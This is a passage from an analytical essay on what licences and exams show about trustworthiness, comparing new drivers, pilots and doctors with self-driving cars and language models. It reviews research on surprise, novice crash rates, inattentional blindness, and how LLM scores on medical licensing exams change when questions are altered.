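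If we apply Duede's argument to licences, it also rules out too much. A driver's brain is opaque too, and people face as many rare events as machines do, so if a record can't justify trust, nobody should trust a new driver either. The case for trusting a new driver depends on other drivers' records, which are more evidence of the same kind, and on the assumption that drivers are alike. So Duede's argument separates people from machines only with the help of the second premise. He was writing about science rather than driving, and he thinks experiments on the models themselves may provide a new kind of justification.

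The World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018) proposes certifying any self-driving car that does at least as well as people, much as drug trials compare a new medicine with existing treatments. Doctors prescribe medicines that nobody fully understands, so medicine offers a precedent for relying on results. But that precedent also depends on a shared architecture. Doctors expect a trial's result to hold for new patients because human bodies are alike, and they are more cautious about children, whose bodies differ.

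### Being right by luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, also holds that a good record is not enough, and that people should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Their belief about the time is reasonable and true, but they don't know the time, because they would have been wrong if they had looked a minute later. The **safety condition** excludes such cases by counting a belief as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. The belief must also be true in similar situations where the person would believe the same thing.

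Vandenburgh's main example is a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which DeGrave and colleagues studied. The network's positive and negative examples came from different collections, and it learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patient's shoulders. Even a correct diagnosis could be unsafe in this sense, because a healthy patient positioned the same way might have got the same answer. The researchers tested this by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 patients, and the network did worse on these images.

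But relying on an irrelevant feature doesn't always violate the condition. Let *x* and *y* each be 0 or 1, and suppose a model has to report *x*. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and when *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant *y* enters the calculation but never changes the answer. Finding a shortcut in a network is therefore a reason to check whether it changes any answers.

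Whether a method meets the condition depends on its surroundings as well as the method itself. A model that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 can provide knowledge in a hospital that almost never sees SARS, but not in one that sees it often. The same applies to people. In a well-known philosophical example, a driver passes through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver has good eyesight and correctly believes it is a barn, but could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh adds that a determined deceiver can fool anyone, for instance by disguising a mule as a zebra, and that only changes likely to occur in use should count against a method.

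So the safety condition doesn't favour people in general, and another of Vandenburgh's examples counts against the inference behind a licence. One company runs 80 per cent of a city's buses, and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The percentage seems too weak a basis for holding the company liable, because it isn't directly connected to this crash. Vandenburgh compares this to a model that looks for a disease affecting 2 per cent of patients and is right 98 per cent of the time because it always predicts that the disease is absent. The inference "most licensed drivers cope with floods, so this one will" also has this form, so an official who issues a licence on that basis doesn't know that this driver will cope.

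A defender of the second premise could answer that shared architecture gives us more than a percentage, because it explains why drivers cope: they see the water, judge its depth and slow down. That's fair, but the official still can't tell whether this learner is an exception. Licensing has to rely on probabilities, which seems acceptable for an authority that issues a million licences and wants few crashes overall. A surgeon about to operate on one patient has more reason to ask whether this diagnosis could easily have been wrong.

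### How far the resemblance goes

Because people share the same basic architecture, other drivers' behaviour helps predict a new driver's, including their mistakes. If most people's instinct on ice is to brake too hard, a new driver will probably have the same instinct, and the right prior for whether they take an icy bend safely might be something like Beta(40, 60), which has a mean of 40%. Similarity to other drivers is therefore a reason to trust a new driver only in conditions that drivers in general have handled well.

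The resemblance between people may also not extend to the skill in question. People are born with similar eyes but have to learn to read scans, and radiologists who trained on different equipment may make different mistakes. The defender can reply that the two people need only be alike in the skill that matters, and that the relevant population for a radiologist is other radiologists with similar training. This reply works well for driving in snow, because a huge number of people have driven in a great deal of it. It works less well for diagnosing a rare disease on a new type of scanner, where the relevant population may be a few dozen doctors whose results nobody has collected.

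People with atypical cognition, such as autism or an attention disorder, get licences by passing the same test as everyone else. If trust depended on resemblance to the typical driver, they would have to prove more, and most people would find that unfair. One answer is that the relevant cognitive architecture is very broad and almost everyone has it. This is plausible for noticing a flood, but less so for guessing what a pedestrian is about to do. Licensing authorities tend to ask whether a condition affects the person's driving and, where it might, to look at that person's own performance. In doubtful cases, then, they replace evidence from other drivers with direct evidence about the person, as in the table.

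### One program in a thousand cars

The second premise also overlooks that machines running the same program are more alike than people are. If 1,000 cars run the same program and each handles 20 flooded junctions, the result is 20,000 trials of a single driver. A thousand people with the same experience would leave 1,000 short records, each useful for predicting how another person would drive only to the extent that people are alike. CIO's *Will self-driving cars have to pass road tests* reports that Sivak and Schoettle would therefore test each new model of automated vehicle rather than every car.

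Pooling results across copies of a program has limits. The condition of the sensors can differ from car to car, and Sivak and Schoettle's discussion of machine vision assumes clean sensors in good working order. Copies also share their mistakes, so if the program misjudges one kind of flood, every car in the fleet may drive into it on the same afternoon, while human errors would be more scattered.

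A large record can still cover a narrow range of conditions. Sivak and Schoettle noted that all the public mileage of Google's cars came from around two cities that Google had mapped in detail, and asked how much of the 1.2 million miles was at night. On a coast-to-coast trip that avoided mountains, a car did 99 per cent of the driving, and they asked why a human had taken over for the other 34 miles. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) reports the same concern about current deployments, which companies begin in safe environments. Human records are selective too, since nervous drivers stay at home when it snows.

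Mcity (2020) proposes drawing test cases for an automated vehicle only from its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. This is sensible if the vehicle never leaves that domain. But a pass would give no direct evidence about how it drives in other conditions, whereas an ordinary human licence lets its holder drive in conditions the test didn't cover.

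After an update to the program, the shared record comes from the old version, but much of the new version may be the same. One simple approach is to give the old trials less weight. At half weight, the machine's 20 successes count as 10, and the new version starts from Beta(11, 1), with a mean of about 0.92. The weight is a matter of judgement, though engineers can inform it by rerunning the old cases on the new version.

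### Why a learner's restrictions suit people better

Young drivers in the United States earn a full licence in stages, through a system called graduated licensing. They first drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions, usually on phone use and night driving. The system is meant to prepare people for hard conditions by having them practise in easy ones. As steering and braking become automatic, drivers have more attention left for everything else.

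Sivak and Schoettle argue that this reasoning doesn't fit software. Limited attention is not a problem for an automated car even on its first mile, and driving by day won't give it a sensor that works in the dark. They write that a car "either has the hardware and software to deal with a particular situation" or doesn't, and if it doesn't, experience in other situations won't help.

This is too strict as a general rule. Most systems handle most conditions with some error rate, and CLIP's results with unfamiliar pictures suggest that varied training can help in conditions the developers didn't have in mind. Data from daytime driving might therefore improve a car's performance at night, but only in the next version, after its makers retrain the program on that data. A teenager usually learns from a month of sunny commutes, but a car doesn't if its program stays fixed.

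Graduated licensing also keeps inexperienced drivers out of danger while they build up a record, and this works for machines too. A teenager's restrictions can end after enough miles on dry roads, but under Sivak and Schoettle's provisional licence for self-driving cars, a car's restrictions would end only after it passed a test that included the conditions they had excluded.

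## How people perform in situations they were not trained for

Licensing relies on the assumption that people who pass a test will mostly manage what the test left out. Research on pilots, new drivers and doctors can check this, and it could support any of three claims: that people cope with new situations, that they fail in ways others already know about, or that they notice when they are out of their depth and slow down or ask for help.

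Drivers make some of the same mistakes, such as those on ice, so past behavior helps predict what the next driver will do even when past drivers coped badly. But trusting a new driver to go out in snow makes sense only if people cope with unfamiliar conditions most of the time. Knowing how people fail helps others guard against their mistakes, and slowing down makes those mistakes less harmful.

### Emergencies in a flight simulator

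Airline pilots train for emergencies repeatedly, and a simulator can reproduce those emergencies safely. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form used in training, and all 18 responded correctly. The researchers then presented the same emergencies differently from the usual training, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

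*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* lists the three emergencies: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; wind shear (a sudden change of wind) near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots also took longer to respond when the emergency surprised them.

Every pilot had a perfect score on the standard version, so it could not have shown who would struggle with the others, much as the ordinary ImageNet test could not distinguish between the fifty networks. Geven's explanation is that drills do not train pilots to recognize an emergency in its many forms. A pilot in a drill knows what is coming and when. This knowledge works rather like a shortcut, because it gives the right answer in training but is missing on a real flight.

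Landman, Groen, van Paassen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise. They noted that Casner's team had not checked whether its pilots were surprised. In their study, 20 airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half got the stall without warning first.

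To surprise the pilots, the experimenters told them that a new part of the session, about illusions of movement, had begun. They then asked each pilot for a rating on a sickness scale displayed low in the cockpit. While the pilot was looking away from the instruments, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

The team scored each recovery on four steps of the official procedure, such as pushing the nose down before doing anything else. For each step, the share of pilots who got it right was 25 to 50 percentage points lower when they were surprised. Fourteen of the 20 pilots completed fewer steps correctly when surprised, and the other six completed the same number. Yet all 20 recovered the aircraft, and none came close to a critical safety limit.

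Whether these pilots coped depends on the measure used. Many would have failed an examiner's checklist, even though a passenger would have been unharmed. The pilots had practised stalls that day, so this was a test of a familiar problem at an unexpected moment. They might have done worse on a problem nobody had taught them. But the practice was short, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist the effects of surprise.

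The mechanism is less settled. Landman and colleagues think a pilot understands events through a mental "frame", and that switching frames after a surprise takes effort. They distinguish surprise from startle, a stress reaction to something sudden, loud or threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Their 26 pilots flew eight simulated flights, with events such as a lightning strike and shifting cargo, while pressing a button once for each odd number they heard and twice for each even one. Pilots who reported more startle pressed more slowly. Surprise had no significant association with speed, although the team had expected one. Sorting numbers is a narrow measure, and a pilot could keep it up while misunderstanding what the aircraft was doing.

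*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the US aviation regulator, describes a growing "brittleness" in the traditional way of preparing crews, which gives them a checklist for each fault. (This reference uses the same word for the weakness of machines.) Modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write all the checklists. Hancock and colleagues want training to build flexible problem-solving instead, which assumes that people have a general ability to adapt and that training can improve it.

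### Successes that nobody records

Real accidents show how bad the failures can get. In 2009 a Colgan Air flight stalled on its way into Buffalo, New York. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* recounts that the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic system meant to save the aircraft. Pilots learn to do the opposite, because pulling back raises the nose and deepens the stall.

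Crashes are a poor basis for judging human adaptability, however, because airlines collect a great deal of data on failures and very little on what crews do to make ordinary flights end well. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) point out that analysts link human error to as many as 80 per cent of accidents, and that some people use this figure to argue for removing pilots.

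The share of accidents that involve human error does not show how well people cope with novelty. In an invented example, 10,000 flights develop a fault that no checklist covers. Crews land 9,990 of them safely and 10 crash, 8 of them partly because of a pilot's mistake. Human error then contributes to 80 per cent of the accidents, even though crews dealt with 99.9 per cent of the faults. If crews had landed only 5,000 of the flights, human error could still have contributed to 80 per cent of the accidents.

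### The first year on the road

New drivers provide much more evidence, because almost everything on the road is new to them at some point. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the road test in Ohio in 2018, and matched police crash reports to those who got a licence. The next table converts the study's totals into approximate monthly rates.

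| Age when licensed | Crashes per 1,000 drivers per month, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers per month, next 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| 17 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| 18 | 20.3 | 13.9 |
| 19–20 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| 21–24 | 13.6 | 10.3 |

In every age group the crash rate fell by between a fifth and a third. *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving* (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003) also found the steepest fall in the first six months. All of these drivers had already passed their test, so many were licensed while they were still learning to avoid crashes.

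Even so, there were only 143 reported crashes per 1,000 drivers over the year, so at least 857 in every 1,000 drivers had none. Ohio requires a report for any injury and for damage of $1,000 or more. Each driver's first year also included an Ohio winter, whatever season they took the test in. This is decent evidence that people cope with ordinary novelty, though some drivers were lucky or were helped by others who got out of the way. It is much weaker evidence about rare events, since a driver can easily go a year without meeting a flooded junction.

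The AAA Foundation's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months of Driving* (2011) says that studies around the world have found that new drivers' crash rates fall sharply over the first 6 to 18 months, whatever age they start. An insurer can therefore predict when a particular 18-year-old's risk will be highest without having met them. It is less clear what new drivers learn in those months. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, interviewed new drivers repeatedly and identified changes in their skill, thrill-seeking and feelings about their new status.

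Safety+Health's *Teen drivers’ crash risk spikes after learner’s permit period ends* describes a study from the US National Institutes of Health that put cameras in the cars of 90 teenagers. Their chance of a crash or near miss was eight times higher in the first three months of driving alone than in the last three months of supervised driving. A difference in skill can't explain all of that increase, because the teenagers had not suddenly become much less skilled when they got their licences. They no longer had an adult in the passenger seat, and they probably also began to drive at other times and with other passengers. This was a distribution shift, and their safe record under supervision was a poor guide to how safely they would drive alone.

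### Whether the driving test predicts crashes

If driving tests measure how well people drive in general, people who do worse on them should crash more. In Ohio, they do crash slightly more. Walshe and colleagues found that each failed attempt before passing was associated with 11 per cent more crashes in the first two months and 8 per cent more over the year, after they adjusted for age, local income and other differences. Crash rates varied more with local income. Drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 37.9 crashes per 1,000 in the first two months, compared with 20.1 in the richest tenth.

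British studies give mixed results on whether faults in the driving test predict later accidents. Baughan and Sexton compared the faults that examiners recorded with accidents over the next six months in *Do driving test errors predict accidents?*, and found no obvious tendency for people with many faults to have more accidents. The type of fault may matter more than the number. *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers. Part 4* covered about 29,500 people who took the test on four days in 1988 and 1989. Faults that showed a lack of awareness were linked to more accidents over the next three years among both men and women, while faults in set manoeuvres were linked to more accidents only among women.

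Such weak links have two mundane causes. First, only people who pass get to drive alone, so the crash records leave out the worst candidates, whose inclusion would have made the link stronger. Second, the test is noisy. In *Driving Tests*, Baughan and Sexton had candidates take the British test twice, and a substantial proportion got a different result the second time. A result that changes so easily can't be much use for predicting how someone will drive over the following year.

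Testing drivers directly in dangerous situations helped only a little in predicting who would crash. In another study led by Walshe, 16,914 new drivers in Ohio faced common crash scenarios in a simulator on the day they passed the road test (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 2023). The group with the best results then had a crash risk 10 per cent below average, and the group with the most dangerous driving had a risk 11 per cent above it. If an average new driver had a 14 per cent chance of crashing in the first year, those groups would have chances of about 12.6 and 15.5 per cent. One of the researchers has a stake in the company that sells the simulator test.

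The gaps between ages and between neighbourhoods are much larger than these small gaps between test results, so new drivers do differ, and the tests pick up only part of the difference. The small gaps therefore don't support the second premise by showing that new drivers are much alike. The limits of the tests fit the account of licensing in which most of the trust comes from what other drivers have done. They also mean that a good result on the same road test would show very little about a machine.

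### Doctors' exams and a gorilla

Medical exams seem to predict performance in practice better. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (2023) examined 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019, for five common diagnoses including heart failure and heart attacks. USMLE (2023), the programme that runs the exams, reports that more than 1,750 doctors treated these patients. Patients whose doctors had scored higher were less likely to die in hospital and went home sooner.

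The programme stands to benefit from this result, and high scorers may differ from other doctors in ways that the exam doesn't measure. Still, answering written questions is very different from treating a sick person, so any link between the two is notable. The study shows that exam results predict how well doctors treat diseases they all learn about, but not whether the same holds for diseases a doctor has never seen.

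*The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on noticing something unexpected in a medical image. Twenty-four radiologists did the familiar task of searching lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

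With only 24 people, the true rate could be from about 64 to 93 per cent, which is high even at the low end. A gorilla is also not a medical finding, and a radiologist who finds the nodules has done the assigned job. The worry is that radiologists may also miss real problems they were not asked to look for, such as a broken rib on a scan taken to look for cancer.

If a machine had missed the gorilla, critics could fairly have called it brittle, because anyone who knew the gorilla was there could point to it. But the result also supports the idea that people share a cognitive architecture. Psychologists already knew that people who are busy with one task often fail to see something obvious but unexpected, which is called inattentional blindness. Most of their evidence came from untrained volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Drew and colleagues tested whether years of expertise would protect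 radiologists, and found that it did not. A weakness found in one group had correctly predicted a weakness in another with very different training.

Psychologists knew about this failure, but most patients don't, and it took an experiment to show that radiologists share it. Every pilot did well in the first set of tests Casner's team ran, but recent crashes still puzzled the team, so they ran a second set. Some human failures are familiar only because somebody looked for them, and engineers can look for machine failures too.

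### Knowing when to slow down

On a hopeful view, human drivers will stop at a flooded road even if they don't know how deep the water is. Baughan and Sexton's results give this some support. People who made more faults in the test tended to be older and more cautious, which may partly explain why they did not have noticeably more accidents. If so, they made up for weaker skills by driving more carefully, which a count of faults does not measure.

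Other evidence points the opposite way. The 90 teenagers with cameras in their cars were four times as likely to accelerate hard, brake suddenly or turn sharply once they started driving alone, which was new to them. The surprised pilots' slower responses shouldn't count as caution either, since a stall needs a quick reaction.

People also have to notice that something is wrong before they slow down. The radiologists did not see the gorilla, so they could not ask a colleague about it. Human caution is therefore more useful when a situation is obviously new, as with water across a road, than when it looks like an old one.

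Of the three possibilities, failure in known ways has the best experimental support. The evidence that people cope comes mostly from everyday records, which are large but include few very unusual situations. The evidence that people reliably know when to stop is the weakest. These findings support the claim about evidence fairly well, because knowing how people fail tells us something about new conditions, but they give less reason to expect that a licensed driver will be safe in a flood.

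### Lapses and gaps in competence

Only some human errors bear on new conditions. A driver who crashes because they misjudged the braking distance on a wet road has a gap in competence, and would probably make the same mistake tomorrow, even if rested and paying attention. If they crashed on that road because they were half asleep, they had the skill but failed to use it, which is a lapse. Wilson (2016) attributes most aviation accidents to inadvertent errors caused by the normal limits of human bodies and minds.

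A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Let *q* be the chance that a person lapses on any given case, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that they would get a case of type *i* wrong even at their best. If every lapse causes an error, their error rate on that type is

*e*<sub>i</sub> = *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose two drivers each make errors in 1 per cent of situations on their home roads. The first knows how to handle every situation but lapses 1 per cent of the time. The second makes errors only with trams, which make up 1 per cent of situations at home, because he never learned to give way to them. Both then move to a city where trams make up 20 per cent of situations. The first driver's error rate stays at 1 per cent, and the second's rises to 20 per cent. The two drivers differ in the same way as models B and A, which also had equal test scores.

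The first driver's lapses don't show how well they would handle floods. If they would handle floods perfectly when alert, their error rate in floods is also 1 per cent. If they would get 30 per cent of floods wrong even when alert, the rate is 30.7 per cent. A record of lapses gives *q*, which helps an employer decide on working hours or double checks, but it doesn't give *c* for the new situation.

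One way to tell whether a person lacks a skill or has it but fails to use it is to repeat the case with the person rested and forewarned. Landman and colleagues did something close to this when they tested pilots on both expected and surprise stalls. Pilots who followed the procedure only when they expected the stall clearly had the skill. Some pilots made mistakes even with a warning, so they also had gaps in their skill.

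But failures due to surprise will be more common in new situations, which tend to arrive without warning, whereas a pilot can be tired on any flight. Inattentional blindness will also be more common in new situations. The radiologists' error was a lapse in the sense that they would have seen the gorilla if someone had told them to look for it. But they missed it because they were busy looking for something else, which causes errors when something unexpected turns up. In terms of the formula, *q* itself rises in new conditions. Errors from surprise are therefore strong evidence about how someone will handle the unfamiliar, while errors from tiredness or a ringing phone are weak evidence.

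This gives the claim about people and machines some support that its defenders seldom mention. A program with fixed weights usually gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its errors don't come from anything like tiredness. Suppose a radiologist and a model both miss 5 per cent of tumours, and 3 of the radiologist's 5 percentage points are lapses from tiredness. Only the other 2 points come from gaps in skill that a different mix of patients could magnify, while all 5 of the model's points could come from such gaps. The person's advantage depends on how many of their errors are lapses, and it disappears if the model's errors are spread evenly across types of case, as model B's were.

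## What it shows when a machine passes a human licensing exam

People and machines can take the same licensing exam, so exams are an unusually clean test of the third premise, that machines lack the support that lets a person's result carry over to new conditions. If a pass is as informative about a language model as it is about a doctor, the premise is false, at least for medical knowledge.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports how fourteen language models scored on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The pass mark is 60 per cent, and human experts score 87. All fourteen models passed. The two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each scored 94.7 per cent, and the weakest, a small model from 2024 named Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.5. Few people would let Llama 3.1 8B treat patients. A new doctor with the same score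 has also spent years in medical school and examined real patients, and the people who set the pass mark could assume that training.

### What has to hold for a score to mean something

On one widely used account, validity is a property of the conclusion somebody draws from a test score, and the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this "argument-based" account from psychology to machine learning. They write it as

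*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for further assumptions, and *I* for the conclusion. The scores support the conclusion only if the assumptions hold. Checking this takes four steps.

The first step is to state exactly what a pass is meant to show. For a medical exam, "a candidate who passes will usually name the right diagnosis or treatment for a real patient" is better than "this candidate knows medicine", which is too vague to check.

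The second is to list the conditions under which the conclusion would follow. The score predicts performance on other questions of the same kind only if the candidate has not seen the exam questions before and they are a large enough random sample. It predicts performance on questions asked in other ways only if it also holds up when the same medical knowledge is tested in a different form. Extending the conclusion to medical practice further requires that the questions cover what doctors do.

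The third step is to gather evidence for and against each condition. Examiners have had decades to do this for doctors, and their evidence includes the link between doctors' exam scores and patients' survival. But that evidence comes from human doctors, so somebody has to gather it again for models.

The fourth step is to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If a model does well only when it can see the answer options, we can conclude that it can pick right answers from lists, but not that it can diagnose patients. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that even a correct reading of a score doesn't by itself justify a decision such as granting a licence, because the decision also depends on its benefits, fairness and wider effects.

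The condition that the questions be unseen may not hold, because exam questions circulate online and may be in a model's training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen some of them. But the models still averaged 81.0 per cent on the questions they could not reconstruct, against 88.4 per cent on those they could. Some of that gap may arise because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Memory therefore seems to explain only a small part of the scores.

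### The same score with a different meaning

An exam has **measurement invariance** between two groups if the same score means the same underlying ability in both. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a maths test taken by native English speakers and people still learning English. A long word problem may be harder for the learners even when they are just as good at maths, in which case their scores understate their maths ability.

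Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal condition:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*X* stands for the candidate's answers, *ξ* for their ability, *g* for their group, and *F* for the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know a candidate's ability, also knowing their group should not help us predict their answers.

This condition could fail when a medical exam is used to compare doctors with language models. Suppose a candidate can name the answer unaided in a share *k* of cases and has a chance *s* of picking the right option in the rest. The expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*s*. A doctor with a *k* of 0.80 who otherwise guesses blindly among four options has an *s* of 0.25 and an expected score of 85 per cent. A model with a *k* of only 0.60 would get the same expected score if it were good enough at spotting which option looks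 right to have an *s* of 0.625. With real patients, who don't come with a list of options, the doctor would be right 80 per cent of the time and the model 60 per cent.

This exam measures two abilities at once, which *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) lists as a typical cause of the problem. If *s* were the same for everyone, examiners could work out *k* from the score. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about keystones has a similar structure, since a short exam works for models only if they misunderstand things the ways people do.

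*GYROval* (2026) describes research by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but models that agreed with one tended to agree with the other too. Response bias, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's.

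Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. The comparison fits personality tests better than medical exams, because a robot has no pulse to measure, whereas a model does produce diagnoses, and these are right or wrong regardless of how it reached them.

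For exams, the evidence against invariance is weaker. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) gave thirteen openly available models retired USMLE questions whose difficulty for real candidates is public. If the exam worked the same way for both groups, models should struggle with the same questions as people. The correlation between human difficulty and any one model's right and wrong answers was at most 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It reached 0.33 with a finer measure, the probability a model gave to the right option. But one person's right and wrong answers would not match the average perfectly either, and the paper gives no human figure for comparison. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the match varies widely from one test to another.

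### Changing the question but not the medicine

A more direct approach is to alter exam questions without changing the medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 USMLE-style questions and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. A candidate who had worked out the original answer should notice that it was missing and choose the new option.

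All six models did worse. Out of 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true loss could be between about 3 and 19 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues took the technique from *None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), which reported that models lost between 10 and 92.5 per cent of their accuracy on general exam questions.

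Students also lose accuracy when "none of the above" is the correct answer, so they too would fail the standard set by Bedi and colleagues, who argue that a model that truly reasoned through the questions would have kept its score. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which this change cut students' average score from 61.4 to 41.8 per cent, a loss of about a third of their accuracy. Tam's team found losses of 30 to 50 per cent in 28 models on general exam questions, so the students were near the better end of that range. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost a smaller share than the students did, although on a different exam.

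Bedi's team did not test any doctors. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) gives a practical reason for leaving people out of such experiments. They would soon notice that "none of the above" was always right, while a model that receives each question separately cannot detect the pattern. Mixing altered and ordinary questions would solve this, and the experiment would be inexpensive to run on doctors.

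Part of the models' loss also comes from unfamiliarity with the format. Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions with a "none of the above" option. When that option was correct, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed, so it can hardly have learned much new subject matter. But it also did worse when the option was present and wrong, so part of the gain may come from choosing that option too readily.

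Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, also found large losses when they tested 21 open models on more than 26,000 altered questions. Some questions had "none of the answers is correct" as the right answer, and others asked for every true statement in a list. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 points lower on the English versions of the exams and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. Doctors would probably lose marks here as well, because lucky guesses become rare. A list of five statements has 31 possible sets of true ones, while the original questions had five options. One small medical model, MediPhi, improved on the Polish exams, but only because it tended to choose "none". The study did not include the leading commercial models.

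Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and had another model grade the free-text answers. The average score of twelve models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and the two models with special medical training lost the most.

| Test-takers | Change to the questions | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Right option becomes "none" | 92.6% | 83.8% | Bedi and colleagues |
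| o3-mini | Right option becomes "none" | 95.6% | 79.4% | Bedi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Right option becomes "none" | 80.9% | 42.6% | Bedi and colleagues |
| Students | Right option becomes "none" | 61.4% | 41.8% | Tam and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Several alterations | 77.3% | 47.0% | Lasik and colleagues |
| Twelve models, average | No options | 82.3% | 50.9% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

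The last row allows a rough estimate of *s*. If the models could name 50.9 per cent of the answers unaided and scored 82.3 per cent with options, they picked the right option in about 64 per cent of the remaining cases, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. This estimate is probably too high, because the experiment kept every question, including one that nobody could answer reliably without the options, which asked which statement about a particular baby tooth was true. The drop in score without options also varies with the material. On one private dataset in *ROUNDS* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 100 per cent with options and 84.8 per cent without.

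Doctors also rule out options, but nobody has measured their *s*. An expert who scores 87 per cent could name about 83 per cent of the answers unaided if they guessed the rest blindly, but only about 64 per cent if they were as good at using the options as these models. Until somebody measures this, the experiments show that exam scores overstate what models can do unaided, but not that they overstate it more for models than for people.

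### Testing on patients instead

Exams are imperfect for everyone, and models can instead be tested directly on realistic cases. They did badly in early tests of this kind. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each exam question to ten notes from hospital records that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 was right on 28 per cent of the real cases overall, and on 29 per cent of those matched to exam questions it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success with the matching patients. For Llama 3 the figures were 48 and 56 per cent. GPT-4 often gave no answer at all, and the matching was crude, since two patients with the same diagnosis can have little else in common.

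*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) compares general practitioners and models on the same tests, which most of these experiments do not do. The models generally did better than the doctors on multiple-choice questions but worse on clinical cases, and they were further behind at taking a history from a simulated patient. This reversal is stronger evidence for the third premise than any fall in the models' scores alone, because it shows that the exam left out abilities that the doctors had and the models lacked.

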